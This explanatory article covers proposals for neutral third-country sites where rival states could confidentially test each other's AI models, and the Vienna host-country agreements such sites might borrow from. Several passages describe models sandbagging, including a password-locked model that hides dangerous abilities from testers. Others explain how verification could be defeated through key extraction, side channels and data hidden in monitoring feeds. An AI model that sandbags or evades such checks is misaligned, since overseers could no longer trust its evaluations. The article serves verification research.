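# Neutral third-country sites for confidential AI model evaluations between rival states

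## Why would rival states test AI models in a third country?

A neutral site for AI evaluation is a proposed data centre where two rival states would test each other's AI models in a third state that sides with neither, such as Switzerland, Austria or Singapore. The proposal comes from the study of verification, the part of arms control that deals with how states check whether their partners keep an agreement. Inspectors can count missiles without acquiring them, but an AI model is a file, and letting a rival examine it closely is nearly the same as handing it over.

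Suppose that states A and B agree that neither will deploy a model able to break into a power grid's control systems without human help. A trains a new model and declares that it lacks this ability. B wants to check that claim itself. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues on how states could check such agreements, calls B the Verifier and A the Prover, because A has to demonstrate that it complies. Under many agreements each state would take both roles, since A will want to check B's models too.

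The Verifier cannot evaluate the Prover's models from a distance. Satellite images and spying help a state understand the broad outline of a rival's AI programme, but they do not reliably reveal particular computations, and a model's capabilities cannot be seen in photographs. The Verifier therefore needs the Prover's cooperation.

### What a test involves, and what each side hides

A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. The tester gives the model a set of tasks, records what it does and scores the result. In the power-grid case, the tasks might be working copies of control software with real flaws in them, and the score might be the share of copies the model breaks into. To run the model, a computer has to load its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A test therefore puts the Prover's weights and the Verifier's tasks on the same machine.

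The Prover worries most that someone will copy the model's weights. Anyone who does has the full model, and a treaty can't undo the copying. The Prover also wants to hide its training methods, because they would help a rival build the next model.

The Verifier also has secrets to protect. A serious test of grid hacking uses real, exploitable flaws, so the Verifier's collection of them is valuable intelligence. A Prover who reads the tasks learns what the Verifier knows about power grids, possibly including the Prover's own. The Prover could also train the model to fail those specific tasks while keeping its general ability intact, which would make a clean result meaningless. Harack and colleagues therefore want both sides to inspect the testing equipment while at least some of the test content stays completely secret.

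*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides the problem into making sure that the right model takes the test, keeping the process secure for both parties, and making the test effective. Simpler arrangements fail on at least one of these points. The Prover could run the test and publish the score, but the Verifier would have no reason to believe it. The Verifier could send its questions over the internet to a model on the Prover's servers, but then the Prover could read the questions, and the Verifier couldn't tell which model was answering.

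A better location does not make the test itself more effective. If the model breaks into the control software, it has the capability, but if it fails, it may still have the capability, because the tasks may have been badly chosen or the model may have been sandbagging, which means performing below its real ability. This makes the power-grid agreement hard to verify, since the Prover has to show that the model lacks the capability. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging among the open challenges of model evaluation, and Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that many important properties of AI systems might remain impossible to verify even if the security problems were solved.

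### The trade-off between transparency and security

The dispute over weights and tasks stems from what Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security trade-off. States believe that the openness they need to demonstrate compliance also makes them less secure. Harack and colleagues consider this the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine. They deliberately assume the hard case, in which armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work and a treaty covers those uses too.

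The trade-off is also technical. Inspectors who visit once can learn little about what a facility will be doing a month later, so credible verification needs a fairly continuous flow of information out of the facility, and every such flow is a path that an attacker might use. However, Harack and colleagues argue that the scrutiny verification brings to each of these paths might leave a facility better protected than it would have been without verification. That seems possible, but finding out would take a lot of engineering.

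Rival states have a reason to put up with the trouble of testing in a third country, because without a way to check compliance they may have to forgo agreements that both would prefer. This is like a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Harack and colleagues point to the late Cold War, when new methods for verifying missiles made more agreements realistic and eventually made possible the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

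Researchers propose solving this problem with a confidential evaluation, a test in which the Verifier never sees the model's weights and the Prover never sees the test content. Both sides learn an agreed result, perhaps only whether the model passed.

### What enclaves and attestation do

The administrator of an ordinary computer can read its memory. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-protected part of a processor that encrypts the data it works on and keeps the keys inside the chip, so the administrator sees only scrambled data. The chipmaker NVIDIA offers a version for AI processors called confidential computing.

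Besides secrecy, each state needs to know what the enclave is doing with its data. Attestation addresses this. The manufacturer puts a private key into each chip. When a program loads, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the code and signs it with that key. Anyone with the manufacturer's public information can then check the signature remotely.

In the power-grid case, the two states would first read and approve the test program. The enclave loads the program and issues the signed fingerprint. The Prover checks that the fingerprint matches the approved program's before releasing the key to its weights, and the Verifier does the same for its tasks. The program then runs the test and sends out the agreed result. Scher and Thiergart think this set-up could ensure that only code approved by both sides runs and that neither side can access the other's data. To guard against a substitute model,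 they would make sure the code and weights in the enclave are the ones the Prover uses in deployment or training.

All of this depends on the key staying inside the chip, and whoever hosts the chip has physical access to it. They can open its casing, tap the wires between processor and memory, or disturb the power supply to provoke errors, and they can practise beforehand on other chips of the same type. An attacker who extracts the key can sign false fingerprints. The distant state then receives a valid statement that the approved program is running, while a different program copies its data. Scher and Thiergart describe the same weakness in chips that report their own location, where someone who steals the key could fake the location.

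An attacker may not need the key. Harack and colleagues note that a detailed record of an AI chip's power use, with a thousand readings a second, can leak data even when confidential computing is switched on. They also hold that attestation can verify software only if the states have verified the hardware it runs on. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing AI chips were secure enough against well-resourced states, which are the attackers that matter here. Enclaves probably make theft harder and slower, but it still matters who has physical access to the machine, and that depends a good deal on which country the machine is in.

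### The siting problem

If the site is in the Prover's country, the weights stay there, but the Verifier has to send its test tasks to a country whose intelligence service would like to read them. The Prover could also tamper with the machine so that a forbidden model passes. If the site is in the Verifier's country, the Prover has to send its weights to the rival it most wants to keep them from, and it may also fear that the Verifier will manipulate the computation and falsely announce a violation.

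Harack and colleagues find that an arrangement like an embassy, in which the visiting state guards its own compound, would only partly fix this. The host can still take the compound by force or, short of that, control which people and equipment reach it and monitor the signals that come out. If either state withdraws from the agreement, the host may also end up with the hardware and whatever is on it, a risk both states will consider before they sign.

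The two risks need not be equally serious. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a Prover has to show that a highly sensitive military model complies with fairly generic rules. The Prover then has a lot to lose and the Verifier fairly little, so a site on the Prover's soil might work, provided the Verifier can satisfy itself about tampering. The power-grid case is harder because the tests are costly and secret too. A third country is worth the trouble mainly in such cases, where each side would refuse to bring its secrets to the other.

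In a third country, neither rival controls the police who guard the site or the engineers who run its power supply, and neither keeps the building if the agreement collapses. Harack and colleagues describe a neutral data centre that both states inspect and monitor, and where nothing enters or leaves without the consent of both. They conclude that hosting verification facilities in a neutral state "might be one of the best overall options".

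Moving the machine to a third country takes it away from both rivals but puts it within reach of the host government, which has its own spies and courts and its own reasons to please one side. A neutral site therefore makes sense only if the host is less dangerous to each rival than the other rival would be. That is plausible for many pairs of states, but it depends on what the host can physically do, what law binds it and how much pressure the rivals can put on it. The rivals could also do without a host and build a matching pair of sites, one on each side's soil, so that each holds something of the other's.

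### Where diplomacy stands

This research is mostly about the United States and China. Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their whole report as an answer to how those two governments would verify a bilateral agreement on AI development. So far the two have only talked about AI risk, and most of the progress came in 2026.

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed guardrails for AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). In September, according to China's commerce ministry, the two sides held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, during its eighth round in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

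Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. Afterwards both governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the official wording from each side. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council promised it "in November 2026". Neither passage mentions inspecting or testing the other side's models. As of mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements had not yet specified who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

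The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, introduced the subject of testing in a speech on 10 November, when he said that the dialogue would share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him more fully as expecting to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is the closest that either government has publicly come to discussing confidential evaluation, but it is still some way off, because two states can compare methods without either having access to the other's models.

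It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place, or where. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count the summit as the promised exchange. The Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), describes an understanding that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI, but mentions no separate session on AI risk. Five days after the summit, Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next dialogue as set for November. Abiri argued that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. The leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

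The politics around the talks both favour and hinder cooperation. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. A neutral site running a Chinese model on American chips would closely resemble such a data centre and might well need an exemption.

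Researchers have proposed neutral test sites, but no government appears to have proposed one or agreed to use one. Harack and colleagues thought in 2025 that construction could plausibly begin immediately. They also wrote that the security problems of such a building had no publicly known robust solution, and that letting two rival states inspect it would make those problems harder to solve.

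## How would a test at a neutral site run?

The most detailed public design for such a site is what Harack and colleagues call a "neutral mutually verified data center". A third state or an international institution runs the building, which stands on the territory of a state that is not strongly aligned with either rival. A site can have a neutral operator without a neutral location, or the reverse. If an international organisation ran a data centre in New York, the police outside would still be American. A data centre in Vienna would have neutral police, but if an American company ran it, the engineers would work for a company from one of the rival states. Harack and colleagues want both the operator and the location to be neutral for sensitive tests.

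A neutral site makes it less likely that someone with a key to the server room works for the other side, and the rivals do their own monitoring in case someone does. Whether a treaty could keep the host's officials out is a separate legal question.

The design also needs a second data centre in the Prover's own country, where the Prover trains and runs its models. The Verifier must learn something about what happens there, or the Prover could bring any harmless model to the neutral site. In the power-grid example, state A is the Prover and state B is the Verifier.

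### Inspecting the building and the chips

Before any secret material arrives, engineers from A and B check the neutral building against its plans and record every machine and cable in it, looking above all for anything that could send data out. This is slow because they have to show that the building contains no hidden transmitter, and transmitters keep getting smaller. Harack and colleagues think the states could convert an existing building, but inspecting it that closely might use up some of the savings from not building a new one.

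Inspectors return when an engineer replaces a broken part, when one state demands an extra inspection, and at random times. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a machine, and cameras, microphones and motion sensors monitor the room. Harack and colleagues argue that several independent systems together can be much stronger than any one of them. If an intruder has a 20% chance of defeating one system and an independent 5% chance of defeating another, the chance of defeating both is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. But sensors in one building share a power supply and a guard force, so they could fail together, and the real figure would probably be higher.

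Nobody can verify the whole structure of an advanced AI chip without destroying it, so the inspectors would probably miss a weakness the manufacturer had secretly built in. This matters a great deal if A is China and the chips are American. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest taking apart a random sample of the chips or overseeing their manufacture, though they class both as technically ambitious.

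### Making sure it is the right model

A then has to show, using a cryptographic commitment, that the model it brings is the one it really uses. A computer runs the file of weights through a one-way function, which turns it into a short string of characters. The string doesn't reveal the weights, but changing even one weight would produce a different string. B receives the string before the weights enter the neutral site. Once they are inside, the machine there computes the string again and compares the two. If A has swapped the model in the meantime, both states see that the strings differ.

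The commitment proves very little if A makes it alone, because A could commit to a harmless model and bring it to the neutral site while running a different one in its data centres. The commitment therefore has to come from equipment in A's data centre that both states have inspected, and be made while the model is running. Harack and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The AI chips can use attestation, which some chips already support, to sign a record of the code and data they are working with. Alternatively, separate devices on the network cables can compute commitments for the data passing through them. These devices still need development, but they could be simple enough for both states to inspect thoroughly. If A's data centre used both methods, A would have to defeat two independent systems to cheat.

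A test at a neutral site shows, at best, whether the declared model has a forbidden ability. Baker and colleagues treat this as only one of four things that a Verifier has to establish. B also has to know that A's records of training and use are accurate, that A's known data centres do nothing undeclared, and that A has no hidden ones. Even perfect tests would not detect a model that A never submits and runs on machines B doesn't know about.

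The neutral site could check that A uses the tested model in its everyday work by repeating some of that work. A keeps records of the questions its model has answered, and B picks a random sample. The neutral machine then runs the committed model on the same questions and checks whether its answers roughly match the recorded ones. Baker and colleagues describe this partial re-running for both training and deployment, and warn that a Prover (here, A) might fabricate records designed to pass. The method also requires computers that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order" and list mutually trusted data centres among the things states would have to start developing early.

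### Loading the weights and the tasks

A now sends its encrypted weights to the site, and B sends its encrypted tasks. Each state sends its decryption key separately and encrypts that key so that only one particular machine at the site can decrypt it. Anyone who steals the drives in transit therefore gets nothing readable. The sensors around the machine matter so much because someone who extracts its private key can read everything, possibly without either state noticing.

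Harack and colleagues also describe a double lock. Equipment at A's data centre encrypts the weights as they leave, using one key from each state, so neither state can open the file alone. If A has no other copy, it can't use its new model until B hands over its key after the test. This gives B some leverage, because A has paid for the training and wants the model. B could withhold its key while the results are inconsistent, and if the agreement collapsed then, A would have to train the model again. A might accept this arrangement for a new commercial model, but a state seems unlikely to accept it for a model its army is waiting for.

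Both states have approved the test program, but B's tasks stay hidden from A, so A can't tell what B is actually testing for. Harack and colleagues give the example of B testing whether A's model can recognise a particular camouflage pattern. B would learn from the result about a possible weakness in A's army, but nothing about power grids.

A has some defences against this. Baker and colleagues suggest that the approved program could let B's tasks run the model but not read individual weights, and could restrict the output to a pass or a fail. A could also ask for a second program to examine B's tasks inside the sealed machine. B would then worry about what that program was looking for, and someone would have to check it too. Harack and colleagues call this the "Who watches the watchers?" problem.

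Harack and colleagues suggest, among other things, that B commit to its tasks before A reveals its checking program. If the tasks contained something improper, B would have to choose between probable discovery and refusing a check that looked plainly harmless. But each checking program works only once, because B can prepare for it the next time. Harack and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem.

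B could also rig its tasks so that every model fails. A would suspect this if a model it believed was harmless failed, but it would have no proof. To guard against this, the states could run the same tasks on an old, freely available model that both know can't attack a grid. If that model also failed, something would be wrong with the tasks.

### Running the test

Once the program starts, the model tries to break into B's copies of the control software. It has to do this without the internet. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme can't by itself verify computations that use outside tools, because a model with a connection could move data in or out. B would therefore have to bring copies of whatever the model might need to look up or download. If B left something out, the model might do worse at the site than in a real attack, and B would underestimate the risk.

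A might also have trained the model to sandbag. In one version that Harack and colleagues describe, the model hides its dangerous abilities unless a question contains a password that only A knows. The commitment would match, the hardware would be clean and the approved program would run correctly, but the verdict would be wrong and nobody at the site would notice. Testers often try to bring out hidden abilities by training a model a little further, but that may not work here because the password lock may leave no trace of the ability for the extra training to strengthen.

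The site could look for such a lock in A's training code and data. It could also apply A's training method to data that both states know, then check whether the submitted model is suspiciously weak for its size. But this would expose A's training methods to more scrutiny, and Harack and colleagues are unsure whether even skilled people with full access would find the lock. They also mention the cruder alternative of capping model size below anything that could be dangerous.

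*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach in a draft agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and inspectors would enforce the ban by tracking AI chips and monitoring their use. Inspectors would not rely on a model's answers, so bad answers could not hide the size of its training run. But the ban would also rule out many useful models, and Scher and colleagues accept that their kind of verification risks leaking sensitive information too.

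### Releasing the verdict and wiping the machines

When the test ends, the machine signs the verdict and sends it to both states, so neither can later claim a different result. The site then deletes the weights and the tasks in a way both states can verify.

One way to prove that the weights have been deleted is to fill a machine's entire memory with random data and then read all of it back. If the machine can return everything, it has no room left for the weights. This works only if the inspectors know how much memory the machine has, so a hidden memory chip would defeat it. Broken drives are a similar problem because they may still hold readable data after they stop responding to commands. The simplest rule would be to destroy every storage device before it leaves the building.

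### How much a pass or fail reveals

A verdict of pass or fail gives B at most one bit of information. After n tests, B has seen one of 2ⁿ possible sequences of verdicts, so it has learned at most n bits from them. It will usually learn less, because it can often guess the result. If B already thinks a pass is 95% likely, the verdict gives it only about 0.29 bits on average.

This is far too little to steal a model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at eight bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits, so with one test a day B would need at least 22 billion years to extract them. But some secrets are much smaller. Whether the model recognises a camouflage pattern is a single bit, which B could learn from one test.

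Repeated tests reveal more if B can choose each one after seeing the last result. Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks and B sets how many the model must solve to count as dangerous. A has agreed to disclose only whether the model reaches that threshold, not its score. If B had to fix all its thresholds in advance, it would need up to 1,000 tests to work out the exact score. If it can adjust the threshold after each test, it can halve the range of possible scores each time and find the exact score in ten tests, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024 (assuming the model performs the same way each time).

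The limit of n bits still holds in this example, but adaptive questioning lets B use every bit to learn something it wants to know. An agreement would therefore need to limit the number of tests per model, and fixing the threshold would also be sensible.

Aborted tests should count towards the limit, because "no result" is a third possible outcome. The timing of a verdict can also carry information. If B's tasks could delay the verdict by any number of seconds up to 1,000, the delay could carry almost ten more bits. The site could prevent this by releasing every verdict at a fixed hour.

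A limit on tests would protect B too. Each time A adjusts a failed model and retests it, A learns something about B's tasks from the verdict. After enough attempts, A might have a model that passes B's test but can still attack other software. B would probably want to replace some tasks before each retest, which is expensive when every task contains a real flaw.

The main argument for a fuller report is that it would help settle disputes. If A learns only that its model has failed, it can't tell which tasks caused the failure or whether they were fair. Baker and colleagues describe a compromise in which the Verifier receives a fixed amount of information beyond the verdict, such as which parts of the Prover's declaration need a closer look. A score out of 1,000 is only about ten bits, so a short report's size is unlikely to be the problem. The states would mostly argue about what it could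 contain.

### An air gap or a network link

The site could have no outside connections, an arrangement called an air gap. This would remove the easiest route for a remote attack. Couriers would bring in the encrypted drives and, separately, the keys. Full isolation is hard to achieve, because sound, stray radio signals and staff can all carry data.

An air gap also makes it harder for the rivals to monitor the site. B's government would like to watch the server room from home, but a live video feed is a data connection. At one megabit per second, a modest rate for video, an attacker could smuggle out the trillion-weight model in about 93 days by hiding the weights in the feed. At a thousandth of that speed, it would take about 250 years. If the monitoring equipment also has to stay offline, both governments depend on the people at the site. Harack and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone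 could reliably verify an air-gapped facility.

If there is a network link, the states can decide what kinds of data may leave and build the gateways to allow only those. The gateways could record all traffic, or use a key from each state to encrypt everything that leaves, so that neither state could read it alone. Harack and colleagues warn that this is imperfect too, because an attacker might hide data in the last digits of timestamps or other numbers, where everyone expects noise.

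Harack and colleagues think that a site that only runs tests could have a full or nearly full air gap. An air gap seems better when the states test a few models a year and can wait for couriers, but a site that had to check models every day would probably need a data link to the outside. The verdict contains very little data, and Harack and colleagues mention signalling it with flags that observers could see from far outside the building.

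### Automated tests or human assessors

B would trust a human assessor's judgement more than an automated test, because a human can notice something odd and follow it up, while the test does only what its programmers thought of in advance. But A would worry about what the assessor might remember, since nobody can wipe a person's memory. No one could memorise a trillion weights, but an assessor could easily remember an idea from A's training code, and that idea might be very valuable to B.

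Harack and colleagues suggest using human assessors mainly when the automated tests find something wrong or B challenges a result. A would have to approve each piece of data before the assessor saw it, and the assessor could send out only one bit per judgement. Afterwards, the assessor might have to agree not to work for any state or leading AI company for several years. In the most extreme version, the assessor would live and work in isolation for years. Harack and colleagues consider this unworkable in most cases but would reserve it for a dispute that might otherwise end an important agreement.

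Microsoft and Huawei offer some precedent for a milder arrangement, since both let governments inspect source code in tightly controlled rooms. But those companies want to sell their products to the governments concerned, which gives both sides a reason to make the arrangement work, whereas a rival state's assessor would be much less welcome.

AI agents could be a third option. Baker and colleagues point out that an agent can design new tests as it goes, like a human, and that the site can wipe its memory afterwards. Using an agent would also reduce the problem with adaptive questions, because it could ask thousands of them inside the sealed machine and B would learn only one bit, as long as only the final verdict left the building.

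In 2025, Baker and colleagues thought it was unclear when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough for this work. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so capability is probably no longer the main obstacle. Trust is a bigger obstacle, because both states would have to accept the same agent. Scher and Thiergart thought an AI evaluator trusted by both sides would be very useful but would depend on favourable developments in the technology.

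### The right to wipe or destroy the machines

Both states might fear that someone will storm the building while their secrets are inside. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest that each state might reserve the right to wipe the machines, or even to destroy everything in the facility that can store data, without asking the other. The loss would usually be bearable, because A would still have its model at home and B would still have its tasks. They would lose some expensive hardware and the time needed to replace it.

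A could abuse this right. If it could see during the test that its model was failing, it could wipe the machines and claim to have heard an intruder. The agreement would therefore have to specify what happens after a wipe. Counting it as a failed test would make A hesitate to use the right in a real emergency. It might be better to void the test and require a new one within a few weeks, with a limit on how often a state can wipe the machines. Neither state should see any results before the verdict, so that it has less reason to interfere.

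The wipe also has to work when someone is trying to prevent it. A's capital couldn't send a signal to an air-gapped site, and if the site did have a connection, an attacker could cut it. A's staff could carry a switch, but an attacker could overpower them. The machines could instead wipe themselves whenever a sensor detects a break-in or a regular signal fails to arrive. This protects the secrets better, but a power cut or a faulty sensor could ruin weeks of testing. Encrypting all stored data would speed up the wipe, because the machine could make the data unreadable by erasing a short key. Even that may not be quick enough against an attacker who already has access to the chip.

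### How secure the machines are

The three groups of researchers agree that the plan is weakest on security against a determined state, but they respond differently. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet, so inspectors and cameras could make up for some of what the chips lack. Harack and colleagues would combine enclaves with constant monitoring by both states. They note that NVIDIA did not design the confidential computing on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. They think no civilian AI data centre in 2025 could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber forces, and that building one that could would take years of intense work.

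Baker and colleagues are more pessimistic about the chips and expect that attackers could break the current enclaves. They cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security chip in 2020, and an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security technologies. They also describe an alternative called a trusted cluster, which relies less on the chips' built-in protections. The Verifier supplies, guards and operates the computers, so it knows that they run the test as agreed. The Prover controls the space around them. It blocks radio signals, searches the operators when they leave and lets out only the agreed amount of data.

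In a trusted cluster, each state looks after the part it worries about most, which makes the arrangement easier to trust than a chip that neither can fully inspect. Such a cluster would fit well inside a neutral site. However, the Verifier's staff would work next to the Prover's weights, so the Prover would have to be very good at searching people. The Verifier would also have to keep its tasks secret from the Prover's supervisors in the same building.

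Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute ran a pilot of confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. The pilot shows that the software can support confidential evaluation between parties that want to cooperate, but it provides little evidence about whether the protections would hold if one of the participants were trying to steal the model.

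Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two hardware projects under way in 2026 that come closer to that question. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system for recomputation, which means repeating a computation to check that its owner described it truthfully. The pilot uses a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips and devices that copy the data on the network cables. The firm is also working on memory wipes and power analysis. A neutral site would need roughly these tools to check that the model A submits is the one A uses, and to clear the machines afterwards.

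Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed where attackers try to defeat verification equipment on racks of H100 servers. A government pays for the attacking team, which controls the technical side of the test plan and publishes its results even when they are unfavourable. The field most lacks this kind of testing. Baker and colleagues found that chip companies rarely ask leading outside researchers to attack their products.

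Amodo gives no results for either project, and neither involves two rival states or a site in a third country. Both use Hopper-generation chips, so they share that generation's vulnerability to physical attack. A government-funded team inside a research cluster is a weaker opponent than an intelligence service with months of access to the building.

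## What do the Vienna headquarters agreements protect?

Only law can oblige a host country's police to stay out of a neutral site, although cameras and seals can show that someone has entered. Austria has accepted this obligation towards two organisations in Vienna whose work relates to nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, signed its host-country agreement in December 1957 and published it in *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the Republic of Austria* (1959). The *Agreement Between the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (CTBTO) and Austria followed in March 1997. The commission is setting up the monitoring system for a ban on nuclear explosions, and its agreement repeats much of the IAEA's.

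Both agreements protect an international organisation, and a site without one would need a different legal basis.

The Vienna agreements protect an organisation from its host state, which a neutral AI evaluation site would need too, but the site would also have to protect the rivals' secrets. The CTBTO's data centre distributes data to member states, so the organisation mainly needs freedom to communicate. An AI site would hold one state's model weights and its rival's test tasks. Neither state may see the other's material, and the site's own staff shouldn't see any of it. Each rival therefore needs protection from the organisation and from the other rival, and the agreements contain almost nothing on that.

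### Control of the seat and the law inside it

Austria gives each organisation the use of its premises and must make sure that nobody dispossesses it without its consent (section 2 in both agreements). Under the CTBTO agreement, Austria owns the building, charges rent of one schilling a year, and does some of the building work. It adapted the premises before the organisation moved in (section 6) and repairs faults in the original design or materials (section 8). These terms are generous for an office, but a neutral site couldn't let the host government do building work. A government repair crew could add a cable after inspectors from A and B had recorded every cable in the building, and the inspectors would have to start again.

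In section 7(a) of the IAEA agreement, Austria recognises the "extraterritoriality" of the seat. The seat is still Austrian soil, though people often take the word to mean otherwise. Austrian law applies inside except where the agreement provides otherwise (section 7(b)), and Austrian courts have jurisdiction over what people do there (section 7(c)). If one visitor robs another in the lobby, an Austrian court can try the thief, although the police need permission to enter and make the arrest. Section 14 of the CTBTO agreement recognises the seat's "inviolability" instead, and Austrian law applies inside on nearly the same terms. An agreement for an AI site could therefore omit "extraterritoriality" without losing any protection.

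The main exception to Austrian law is the organisation's power to make its own regulations (section 8 for the IAEA, section 15 for the CTBTO). It can make any regulations its work requires, and Austrian laws that conflict with them don't apply inside the seat. For example, if Austria required every operator of a large AI system to keep logs for a regulator, the site could forbid such logs. If Austria objected, arbitrators would decide, and the site's rule would apply until they did.

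This power would suit an AI site well, but it has limits. Reasonable fire and sanitary rules still apply, so even a sealed, radio-proof server room would need exits and alarms that satisfy the Austrian authorities. European Union law is another difficulty, because both agreements define "laws of Austria" as Austria's constitutions and the acts of its authorities, whereas EU regulations apply in Austria without any Austrian act. A new agreement should address EU law expressly, though Austria alone might not be able to grant an exemption from it.

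### Entry by officials

Under section 9(a) of the IAEA agreement, no Austrian official may enter the headquarters seat on official business without the Director General's consent. The text has no exception, even for fire, but the Director General can designate other officers to act in their place (section 1(c)), so a designated duty officer could admit the fire brigade within minutes.

The CTBTO agreement adds an exception in section 16(a), which lets officials presume consent to enter in the event of fire or a life-threatening emergency but requires them to leave immediately if the organisation asks. The equally authentic German text, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt as *Abkommen zwischen der Republik Österreich und der Vorbereitenden Kommission für die Organisation* (1997), refers to a fire or *other* life-threatening emergency. On that wording, a lawyer could argue that a small fire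 in an empty server room doesn't justify entry, while the English text plainly allows it. Since server rooms are usually empty, an AI site's agreement should specify whether officials may enter in that case.

The exception is risky for an AI site because fires are easy to stage, and a spy could come in with the fire crew. The IAEA's rule protects secrets better, but a host is unlikely to accept that its firefighters must wait for permission while people are trapped. It would be better if the machines erased their encryption keys as soon as anyone opened the doors in an emergency. The crew could then enter at once and would find only encrypted drives.

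The ordinary consent rule also needs to change, because under both agreements the head of the organisation alone can consent to entry. A director who favoured A, or who was under pressure from the host, could let in a team to copy B's tasks. Entry to the rooms with secret material should require the consent of both rivals.

Austria must also post police at the boundary of each seat and exercise due diligence to keep intruders out, but the police go inside to keep order only if the organisation asks (sections 10 and 17). Due diligence means making a proper effort, so Austria would not necessarily be in breach if a skilled foreign intelligence service broke in. The CTBTO must also consult the government when it writes its security rules (section 17(d)). An agreement for an AI evaluation site should omit this requirement, because the host would learn how the organisation guards the building.

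### The laboratories at Seibersdorf

The closest thing to an AI test site in these agreements is a laboratory. The IAEA runs several at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna, and one of them analyses samples of reactor fuel that member states supply. The agency took on this work after the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970. The laboratory opened in July 1974 in a building rented from an Austrian research centre, according to the government's explanatory notes in the Nationalrat's *Abkommen zwischen der Republik Österreich und der Internationalen Atomenergie-Organisation betreffend die Laboratorien* (1982). (The Nationalrat is the lower house of Austria's parliament.)

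An agreement that Austria and the International Atomic Energy Agency signed in 1982 makes the laboratories part of the agency's headquarters seat, so the headquarters rules on entry, archives and immunity apply there too (*The Text of an Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1990, Article I). Article VII refers every question that the 1982 agreement leaves open to the earlier headquarters agreement. A similar agreement could extend the protection of an organisation that Austria already hosts to a data centre, if the organisation's mandate allowed it.

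Austria obtained substantial concessions in return, because the laboratories handle radioactive material. Either side can demand a joint inspection of the safety measures (Article III), and the government told the Nationalrat that Austria could do so at any time. Under Article V(2), Austrian officials may enter if the IAEA can't control an incident and immediate action is needed to protect people or property from grave and imminent danger. The government acknowledged in its notes that this went beyond the headquarters agreement, since officials need no invitation. It also goes beyond the CTBTO exception, because danger to property is enough and the officials don't have to leave when the organisation asks. The text doesn't specify who decides that the IAEA has lost control. Austrian law also governs liability for nuclear damage, and the IAEA must insure itself against claims (Article VI).

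An AI site would probably face similar demands. In the power-grid case, it would run real attacks on control software that Austria's own grid might use. Both headquarters agreements require the organisation to agree on safeguards with Austria for facilities that might endanger health, safety or property (section 5 for the IAEA, section 12(a) for the CTBTO). Austria could reasonably argue that the AI site is such a facility.

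Inspections by the host state would be harder to accept at an AI site than at Seibersdorf. An Austrian expert can probably check shielding and waste at Seibersdorf without learning much about the state that sent a sample. An inspector who examined an AI site's machines closely enough to be sure that no model could escape would probably also be able to steal a model. A compromise might be to let the host check the air gap from outside the server room, by confirming that no cable leaves it.

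Section 47 of the IAEA agreement gives Austria another way to ask for access. If Austria thinks its security requires precautions that affect the agreement, it must approach the IAEA and settle them by mutual agreement. In its notes in the Nationalrat's *Abkommen zwischen der Republik Österreich und der Internationalen Atomenergie-Organisation über den Amtssitz* (1958), the government interpreted its freedom more broadly, holding that Austria kept the right to take security measures and had to involve the IAEA only when they might affect the agency's work. The CTBTO agreement has no such clause, and the rivals would want their own agreement to omit it too.

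### Are encrypted weights "archives"?

Both agreements make archives inviolable wherever they are (section 21 for the IAEA, section 16(c) for the CTBTO). If A's weights count as archives, the agreements prohibit Austrian officials from searching or seizing them, even outside the building.

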